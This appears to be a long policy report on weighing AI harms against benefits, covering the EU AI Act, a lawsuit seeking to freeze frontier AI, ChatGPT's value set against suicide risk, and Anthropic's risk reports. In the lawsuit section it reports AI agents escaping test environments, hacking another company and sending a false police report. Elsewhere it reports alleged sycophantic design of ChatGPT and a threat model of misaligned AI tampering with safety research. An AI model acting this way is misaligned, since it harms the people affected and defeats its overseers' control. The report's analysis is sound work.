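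Relying on intended purpose also gives the provider some control over how its system is classified. EU medical device law does the same. A company that sells a chatbot for diagnosing illness must get it approved as a medical device, while a company whose general chatbot answers the same questions usually does not. Yet Bean and colleagues' experiment suggests that the general chatbot may be riskier, because members of the public use it without a clinician.

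A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in this sense. Boine and Rolnick point out that OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its proposal, but the proposal kept the approach of a February 2020 policy paper. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Boine and Rolnick compare this to fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

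The final Act deals with part of the problem by making a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, take on the provider's duties for the high-risk system. This works well when a company deliberately chooses the high-risk use, but it does little when a pupil or patient decides what to use a chatbot for.

### A second set of rules for models

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently. Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (Open-source providers are exempt from some of this.)

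Providers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk". In the Act's definition, as summarised by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, systemic risks come from a model's high-impact capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, because of either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, then assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

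The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 18 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The two models would probably have very similar abilities.

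The threshold only creates a presumption. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. Its criteria for doing so include the number of registered users, and it presumes a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The law therefore takes some account of exposure, but the number of businesses with access doesn't show what they do with the model.

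### Modelling, estimating and accepting risk

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

For models with systemic risk, signatories have to look for possible dangers and always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, they develop scenarios of how the model could lead to harm, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. SaferAI's calculations for cyberattacks are one way to do this, but the Code doesn't require a dollar figure or any other number. A provider may describe a risk as "low" or place it on a grid.

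The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of risk, based at least on the model's capabilities, and explains why a model below a certain tier is safe enough. It also leaves a margin for test errors and failed safeguards. It must judge each systemic risk separately and all of them together, and can go ahead only if it finds them acceptable. The Code gives no formula for combining, say, a risk of manipulation with a risk of cyberattack.

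The criteria do not include benefits, so a model with unacceptable risks remains unacceptable even if it is very good at designing medicines, and a model with acceptable risks does not have to be useful. This avoids having to weigh saved hours against possible deaths. However, the provider sets its own tiers, presumably with the product's value in mind, so benefits may still affect the decision without appearing in the explanation.

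Elsewhere in the Act, the Commission does consider benefits. When it decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list, it takes into account, among other factors, how large and how likely that use's benefits are. This is easier to judge because officials consider one kind of use at a time.

### The timetable after July 2026

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems and added a ban on "nudification" apps, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

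| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The Act's original bans | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Ban on nudification apps | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for the listed high-risk uses | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

The EU is therefore applying its rules for models well before most of its rules for uses. A developer already has to assess whether its model could help someone plan a cyberattack, but a company that uses the same model to rank job applicants has until December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements for that use. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, apply in the meantime.

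### Can a model be assessed apart from its use?

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that lawmakers should mostly regulate uses of AI. A model that screens tenants and one that screens job applicants raise similar worries about fairness, so one set of rules can cover both. A general-purpose model might write children's stories, legal documents or computer code, and each raises different worries. Wang and colleagues think rules for the model itself have to leave out the details that matter, and so end up broad but shallow.

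They make a similar argument about testing. If software has one task, evaluators know what success looks like and which inputs to expect, and others can repeat the test. For a general-purpose model, evaluators have to choose the tasks themselves, and the company may later change the model's behaviour with further training or new instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that evaluating a model in isolation "cannot adequately surface concrete harms", because the harm comes from the model and its application together. For example, no test of GPT-4 alone could have shown the difference between the two Turkish tutors.

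They also criticise thresholds based on computing power. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models. It may also catch harmless ones, such as climate models. The EU's threshold is less likely to catch harmless models of this kind because it applies only to models that are already general-purpose, but it can still miss dangerous ones. Rules about a technique can also push companies towards a different technique with the same result. When the EU restricted crops made with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be no safer.

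The best reply is that some hazards are easier to find in the model, and sometimes only the developer can look for them. A hospital or a small software company could not run a laboratory trial like Active Site's, and would not normally have access to a model without safety filters. If 10,000 companies build products on one model, it makes little sense for each of them to check whether it can help someone make a virus. The developer can check once and share the result, so the companies can concentrate on what is particular to their own products.

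Wang and colleagues accept some of this. They note that only a few upstream providers control the core components, and they do not think these companies should escape responsibility. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties when three conditions hold: regulating the use is impractical; the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule does more good than harm. Biological weapons seem to meet the first condition, since punishing someone after an outbreak would be too late. Whether they meet the second depends on uplift, which is still hard to measure.

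The Code also requires providers to consider the context in which a model is used, including the tools it can reach, how they release it, how many people use it and how capable potential attackers are. They must also monitor what happens after release. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to the compute threshold, which decides which models providers must assess this way, than to the assessment itself.

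Experts tend to favour checks on models before release. Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 people with expertise in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction, or discrimination. Depending on the type of risk, 70–86% agreed that risk assessments before deployment would be effective, and 62–87% said the same of outside audits. Respondents were asked to assume that the measures were well executed and overseen by competent regulators, and only 7.9% of the sample came from industry. The survey shows support for these checks but can't show how much harm they prevent.

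### Banning a use by name

The EU AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. These apps turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Applying a rule like this doesn't require knowing how capable the underlying model is or adding up its other uses. Lawmakers had to weigh harm against benefit only once, and the judgement was easy because undressing people in pictures without their consent has no benefit worth protecting. A court can also make distinctions that a model cannot, because it can hear evidence about whether the person in a picture consented.

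Some of the Act's older bans are even more specific about the setting. The Act bars employers and schools from using AI to infer the emotions of staff or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons, but similar software may be legal in other settings.

A ban on a named use is easiest to enforce against a company that advertises the use. It is much harder to enforce against someone who runs an open-weight image model at home, because there is no app to remove and the authorities have to find the person. Lawmakers also have to know about a harmful use before they can name it. This ban came years after such images had become common, and a delay that long would be unacceptable for a use that could start an outbreak.

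### A lawsuit against more capable models

On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for a much broader order in their lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order would bar each company from developing or deploying a system more capable than its best one on the day of the complaint, and from letting AI autonomously run research into more capable systems.

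The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. It also cites an AI agent that gained access to an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the defendants' leaders on the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

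That figure supports the order less than it may seem to, because Amodei was talking about the future of AI as a whole. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) adds that he gave a 75% chance of things going well. To decide whether to stop these five groups, a court would want to know how much the 25% would fall if they stopped and others did not. Nobody has measured that, and a court can't infer it from an executive's guess about the whole field.

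The legal claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: developing AI that improves itself, working towards artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains as harm to public health and enjoyment.

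Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, writes that the 63-page complaint relies on the "unfair" part of the law as well as the "unlawful" part. The difference matters here. A practice that breaks another law can be unlawful however useful it is. For unfair practices, California courts have used several tests:

- Some weigh the usefulness of the practice against the gravity of the harm to its victims.
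- Some ask whether the practice violates a policy set out in a particular law.
- Some ask whether it causes a substantial injury that its benefits do not outweigh and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided.

Public nuisance law involves a similar comparison. The interference with the public has to be unreasonable, and judges decide this largely by comparing the gravity of the harm with the social value of the conduct. It is not settled which test of unfairness would govern this case, but there are at least two ways a judge could end up weighing frontier AI's benefits against its harms.

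That would be close to an aggregate assessment, and a particularly difficult one, because existing products would stay on the market and the judge would have to compare the added benefits of models that do not exist yet with their added harms. Evidence about today's chatbots in schools or clinics would be of limited help to either side.

The order also doesn't match the evidence very well. The incidents in the complaint involved existing systems, which a freeze on more capable ones would leave in use. The freeze could also delay safer models, and newer models were safer in Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity test. A company could release a safer model only if it was no more capable than the company's best model in November, and someone would have to decide what "more capable" means for a model that is better at mathematics but worse at hacking.

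The plaintiffs' best argument is about irreversible harm. If a future system could escape human control, a court that waited for proof would act too late, and rules for particular uses would not help, because the danger would not come from anyone's intended use. This is much the same as the case for checking models before release, and it supports a requirement to demonstrate safety at least as well as it supports a freeze. Florida, which is suing OpenAI over harm to users, has asked that there be no new models without outside oversight, which is closer to such a requirement than to a freeze.

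Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the case for this particular order is much harder to make. He thinks the complaint equates incomplete understanding of AI with an inability to control it, and points out that people also use aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict perfectly. Proving that AI is dangerous also would not prove that a court may suspend a whole field of technology. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports similar doubts among lawyers about suing before a disaster has happened. The plaintiffs say they have already been injured because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI.

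As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and the other companies did not immediately reply.

Some of the same companies also face the opposite complaint. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit claiming that they coordinated to slow AI development and that this may have harmed paying subscribers. Those subscribers would have received a less capable product for their money, while the nonprofits are mostly concerned with people who might be harmed whether or not they use the products.

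## ChatGPT: setting the value to users against harm to some of them

ChatGPT is an obvious product to try adding up harms and benefits for. More than 1.2 billion people use it every week, according to DoNews (2026), a Chinese news site that cites Bloomberg. Economists have estimated what chatbots are worth to their users, and OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis. These figures are enough to start filling in the weighted sum of benefits and harms.

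### What people would accept to give up AI

Most people pay nothing for ChatGPT, so OpenAI's revenue is a poor guide to its value. Economists prefer consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated this surplus by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user.

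| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user has fallen slightly since March, so the increase in the total came from new users.

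The 2026 totals are a better basis than an older, better-known estimate. In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Americans had gained about $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in US revenue for four leading companies (quoted in *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). They multiplied $98 a month by 82 million users and 12 months (*Accounting for free goods in GDP*, 2025). The estimate is hard to check because that paper gives $98 as the average for July 2025 and mentions only a small survey of 502 people in December 2024.

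Even these estimates depend heavily on a minority of users. The average is about eleven times the median, and if every user valued AI at the median, the March total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. About 12% of people refused to give up AI even for $500. Counted at $500 each, they would account for $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them may run a business with AI and need far more than $500 to stop, in which case the total is too low. Others may have refused without much thought because the question was hypothetical.

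The survey also asked about all AI tools together, so the total is not the value of ChatGPT alone. About 81% of respondents used ChatGPT, but the average respondent used 2.6 products, and someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between people who used one tool and people who used several, which may mean that the tools are close substitutes. If so, the value that ChatGPT adds beyond its rivals could be a small part of the $183 billion. The harm that ChatGPT adds would also be smaller if people in crisis would otherwise have had much the same conversations with another chatbot.

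### Products that users wish nobody had

A more basic objection comes from research on social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Then they asked about a plan in which all participating students at the same university would leave together. The researchers said they would carry out the plan if they could recruit two-thirds of the university.

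On average, users wanted $59 to quit TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to quit, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Many stayed on the apps mainly because they feared missing out. Under the usual method, the $59 would count as a benefit of TikTok, although part of it compensates users for being left out, a harm that TikTok itself creates. The pattern did not hold for smartphone maps, where users asked the same questions still placed a large positive value on having them.

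Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked only the first kind of question, so their total could include the same error. Three of the social media researchers have since looked for a similar trap in AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. Parents offered over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. Some parents also learned that pupils in the Turkish school experiment had done worse on exams after using a plain chatbot. Learning this made them much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills but hardly changed what they would pay. It also increased the share who would prefer a world where no students could use AI, from 44% to 57%.

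This is good evidence of a trap in schooling, where pupils compete for grades and places, but weaker evidence about ChatGPT as a whole, because the parents were not answering about their own use. Nearly half of the people in the March 2026 survey used AI for work, and some of them may need it mostly to keep up with colleagues. But when someone asks for a recipe or help with a broken boiler, nobody else is worse off, and ChatGPT is more like a map. To correct the total, researchers would have to ask adults how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to lose access together.

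### More than a million people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was 1.2 million people. If the share is the same today, the number is about 1.8 million. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group.

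These estimates are uncertain because the conversations are so rare. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases. If the true figure were 0.10% of users, a system that found nine in ten of them but wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else would report 0.15%. Four in ten of the people it flagged would not be planning suicide. A system that missed more cases could instead report too low a figure.

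Even a perfectly accurate count of people in distress would not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed or helped, because many people think about suicide whether or not they have a chatbot. Without ChatGPT, some of these users would have called a friend or a crisis line, and others would have told nobody.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a similar calculation about deaths. He said that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide worldwide, so if a tenth of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 may have talked to it beforehand (Fortune, 2025). (The World Health Organization's figure of 720,000 deaths a year would make it about 1,400.) "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. But roughly this many users would be expected to die by suicide if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide. The figure excludes anyone whose life ChatGPT saved and doesn't show which of the deaths it contributed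 to.

Even a single death can be hard to attribute. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, are suing OpenAI. The family's side told PolitiFact that ChatGPT had offered to write a suicide note and encouraged him on the night he died. OpenAI said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a long series of conversations can contain both good and terrible responses.

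### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

Randomised trials could in principle measure the effects of chatbots, but the existing ones mostly concern loneliness and general wellbeing. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials to test going without AI. The trial randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had used ChatGPT on other devices.

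The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.10 standard deviations, which means the average person among them was less lonely than about 54% of that group. They also saw more people in person. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. The researchers found no significant change in participants' emotional state or broader wellbeing, and no change in how long they worked.

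The difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the trial ended, when people could use AI again. This gives the finding some support, but only 442 of the 625 people answered the follow-up survey. By the end of the trial, more people had dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), and everybody knew which group they were in. The main result was only moderately strong statistically (p = 0.03).

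The trial also left out the people who value AI most. Participants had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, or about $173 a month, while much of the value in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey comes from people who would want more. The two studies describe different users, so the loneliness in one can't be subtracted from the dollars in the other.

Other trials used different comparators and got different results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who talked for longer ended up lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how long to talk, so increasing loneliness could have led to heavier use. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show the effect of having one. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

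*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 21-day trial in which people either chatted with Replika, an AI companion, or played word games. Among the 183 participants, the two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app for students, loneliness fell faster among students with the app than in the control group. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) suggests this was partly because Flourish encouraged them to do things with other people. As with the Turkish tutors, the product's design seems to matter a good deal.

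None of these trials can measure the most important effect, which is the one on people at risk of suicide. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that researchers know comparatively little about how people with suicidal thoughts, delusions or mania use chatbots. There may be real benefits. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) points out that millions of people rely on general-purpose chatbots as their main or only source of mental health support, though the chatbots sometimes underestimate the risk of suicide.

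### Incident reports and eight lawsuits

Another way to look for harm is to collect reports of it. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, relies largely on news stories. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from people who said a chatbot had damaged their mental health or that of someone close to them. Many described delusions that the chatbot seemed to confirm, and four described a suicide. The researchers treat the accounts as early warning signs and say they cannot tell from them how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

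Reports like these don't show how much people used the product. Waymo can divide its crashes by 271 million miles, but a person who reports a chatbot's harm doesn't know how many similar conversations ended well. Suppose a database received 200 reports one year and 400 the next. If people had three times as many conversations in the second year, the rate of reports per conversation would have fallen by a third. The number of reports also depends on press coverage and on whether lawyers are looking for clients. Almost nobody files a report when a chatbot helps them, for example by persuading them to call a friend. Such databases can reveal unexpected kinds of harm, but they can't show whether a product does more harm than good.

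Lawsuits have similar limits as evidence. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT.

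OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the allegations may concern events before that launch, but also that Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

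If the states prove their allegations, they will have shown that ChatGPT seriously harmed particular people and that OpenAI misled the public. They do not have to show that ChatGPT harmed more people than it helped. The cases also concern many teenagers, but the estimate of consumer surplus covers only adults aged 18 to 64.

### How many deaths would cancel the benefit?

To compare dollars with deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates every year. The 2024 figure is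 $13.7 million.

break-even number of deaths = yearly value to users ÷ value of a statistical life

The table applies this to several estimates of the benefit. For scale, it compares the results with the roughly 49,000 suicides a year that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recently counted in the United States.

| Estimate of yearly benefit | Amount | Break-even deaths | Compared with all US suicides |
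|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tools, 2024 | $97 billion | 7,100 | 14% |
| All AI tools, July 2026 | $183 billion | 12,900 | 26% |
| All AI tools, March 2026, with every user at the median | $16 billion | 1,100 | 2% |
| ChatGPT alone, if it adds a tenth of the July 2026 total (invented) | $18 billion | 1,300 | 3% |

The relevant figure is net deaths, those that AI causes minus those that it prevents. At the highest estimate of the benefit, AI tools would have to raise the number of suicides by more than a quarter to cancel the benefit through suicide alone. An increase that large seems very unlikely and would probably be visible in national statistics. At the two lowest estimates, an increase of 2% or 3% would be enough, and it would be very hard to detect because the number of suicides can change by that much from year to year anyway.

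Whether the net figure is above or below zero depends on two shares that nobody has measured. Suppose a million Americans a year tell a chatbot about suicidal plans. If 0.3% of them die because of the conversations and 0.2% survive because of them, the result is 1,000 extra deaths, or a loss of $14.2 billion. If the two shares are reversed, there are 1,000 fewer deaths and a gain of the same size. The loss would cancel most of the $16 billion benefit, and the gain would nearly double it. Neither would change a benefit of $183 billion much, since that would disappear only if the share who die exceeded the share saved by about 1.3 percentage points.

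A trial could hardly settle this. If 0.5% of such people would die within a year without a chatbot, researchers would need roughly 86,000 of them in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.6%. Researchers would also struggle to justify choosing at random which suicidal people get a chatbot, when it might either cause or prevent their deaths.

The sum leaves out harms such as psychotic episodes that people survive, families' grief, and deaths from bad medical advice, even though the trials of health advice suggest that chatbots can mislead people at home. It also leaves out benefits to people other than the user, such as a patient whose doctor finds the right diagnosis with AI.

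### Can small gains to many people outweigh a death?

Some philosophers would reject the sum even if every number in it were correct. John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that suffering does not add up across people. If many people each have a mild headache, nobody experiences anything as bad as a migraine. He applied this even to deaths, and thought that someone with a drug that could save either one stranger or five others had no duty to save the five.

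T. M. Scanlon reached a less extreme view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He held that people should act on principles that no individual could reasonably reject, which means comparing one person's objection with another's. In his best-known example, a technician called Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought it should do so however many people were watching, because no viewer's disappointment is comparable to Jones's suffering. But he allowed the number of people to count when the harms on each side are similarly serious.

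On this view, a benefit worth $11 a month to a typical user does not justify accepting the death of a teenager, even when there are 115 million users. The total benefit is large, but no single user would lose anything close to a life by going without ChatGPT.

Defenders of adding up harms and benefits reply that everyone accepts such tradeoffs elsewhere. Alastair Norcross pointed out in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that a much lower speed limit would save many lives, yet few people think it is wrong to keep the higher one for convenience. He also argued that one death seems less bad than some very large number of severe injuries, and that those seem less bad than a still larger number of slightly milder ones. If such comparisons continue down to headaches, and if "worse than" is transitive (when A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then enough headaches are worse than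 a death.

Another reply is that, before anyone knows who will be harmed, each person could prefer a useful product with a tiny chance of death to no product, as people do when they drive. The value of a statistical life is based on this kind of choice. With the March 2026 figures, the break-even yearly risk of death is about one in 9,500 for the average user. For the median user, whose access is worth about $138 a year, it would be about one in 100,000. So a risk that looks acceptable on average could be around ten times what half of users would accept in exchange for access.

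The argument from risk would be more convincing if all users faced a similar risk. A healthy adult who uses ChatGPT to write emails probably faces almost none, while someone with delusions or suicidal thoughts may face a lot. Some of those at risk are children, who cannot consent to it as adults can.

Even someone who rejects the sum still needs better evidence. If ChatGPT saves some suicidal people and contributes to the deaths of others, the interests on both sides are equally serious, and Scanlon would let the number of people on each side count. The two unmeasured shares would then matter more, because the $183 billion could no longer outweigh them. They would be irrelevant only on Taurek's more extreme view, which few people accept.

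### Decisions that do not need the total

Most practical decisions about ChatGPT concern changes to it, which are much easier to assess because they don't require an estimate of its overall value. Suppose a new safeguard slightly annoys 115 million American users, at a cost of $1 each per year. At $14.2 million per death, the safeguard would be worthwhile if it prevented more than eight deaths a year. Many people who reject adding up small harms across people would support it too, because each user's annoyance is minor compared with a death.

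Another approach is to compare two versions of the product. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm for OpenAI found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This evidence is limited because OpenAI ran the comparison, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, and a better answer may not change what a person does. But it is a good reason to prefer the newer model for these conversations. OpenAI could also give a new safeguard to a random half of users first and see whether they are more likely than the other half to contact a crisis line. This would be far less objectionable than withholding help altogether.

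Regulators could require better data without first deciding whether ChatGPT does more harm than good. For example, OpenAI could report how many people of each age it flags, how many real cases its system misses, and how often ChatGPT's answers fall short. Outside researchers would need some access to check these figures, with protection for users' privacy. The figures would provide the count of exposure that is missing from incident reports.

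Courts can decide whether OpenAI misled people about safety by comparing what the company said with what it knew. Testers can check whether the protections for teenagers work by opening accounts as 14-year-olds. A state could reasonably require stronger protections for teenagers without changing adults' access, because the benefits, the risks and the ability to consent differ between the two groups.

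By contrast, anyone assessing a proposal to withdraw ChatGPT altogether would need some estimate of the chatbot's overall benefit and harm. That estimate would have to account for how many people would move to another chatbot and whether the new one would be any better for them.

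## Anthropic's risk reports: a company judges its own models as a whole

Anthropic has published an overall judgement of this kind about its own models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of its stated aims is that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". The third version took effect in February 2026, and the company had amended it four times by July. The policy commits Anthropic to regular risk reports that cover all its public models and some that only its staff can use.

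### An exact threshold and a loose rule

Earlier versions of the policy relied on if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to put certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. When it introduced version 3, Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell whether a model had reached one of these levels. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a laboratory trial that Anthropic supported left the matter ambiguous. Version 3 therefore relies more on written arguments about risk, in reports every three to six months.

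Each report has to describe the threats, the evidence about the models and the safeguards, then assess the remaining risk for each threat and overall. It also has to include a "risk-benefit determination". The policy covers this in one sentence, which requires Anthropic to explain whether, and if so why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. The policy does not specify which benefits count, how to measure them or how far they should exceed the risks.

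Other parts of the policy are much more exact. One threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if, among other conditions, automation plausibly doubled the pace of progress, so that one year brought two normal years of progress. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, together a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

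The policy also requires more detail about benefits when the risk is high. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and analyse the benefits of continuing. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, must then approve the report. In other cases, only the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy have to approve it.

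### Four threats, and the harms left out

The first two reports under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February and its *Risk Report* (2026) of August 14, grade the same four threats in words.

| Threat | February grade | August grade |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
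| Existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

In the first threat, an AI with broad access inside an organisation makes a later catastrophe more likely by tampering with the organisation's systems or decisions. For example, it might alter the results of safety research.

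It is sometimes hard to tell which grades have changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post about the report for security specialists, describes the grade for automated research as staying at "low", but the February table has "very low". Anthropic may have changed the grade in between, since METR (2026) expected an updated version of the February report.

In August, Anthropic also raised its February risk grade for existing kinds of weapon from "very low" to "low", because the original grade had relied on a safeguard that was partly missing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company discovered that contractor chats had gone unfiltered for eleven months. There is no public sign that anybody used the gap to work on a weapon.

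The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses other harms through separate policies and research. The reports therefore do not rate the risk of bad medical advice, lost learning or harmful conversations with people in crisis, and they cannot show whether Claude does more harm than good in ordinary use.

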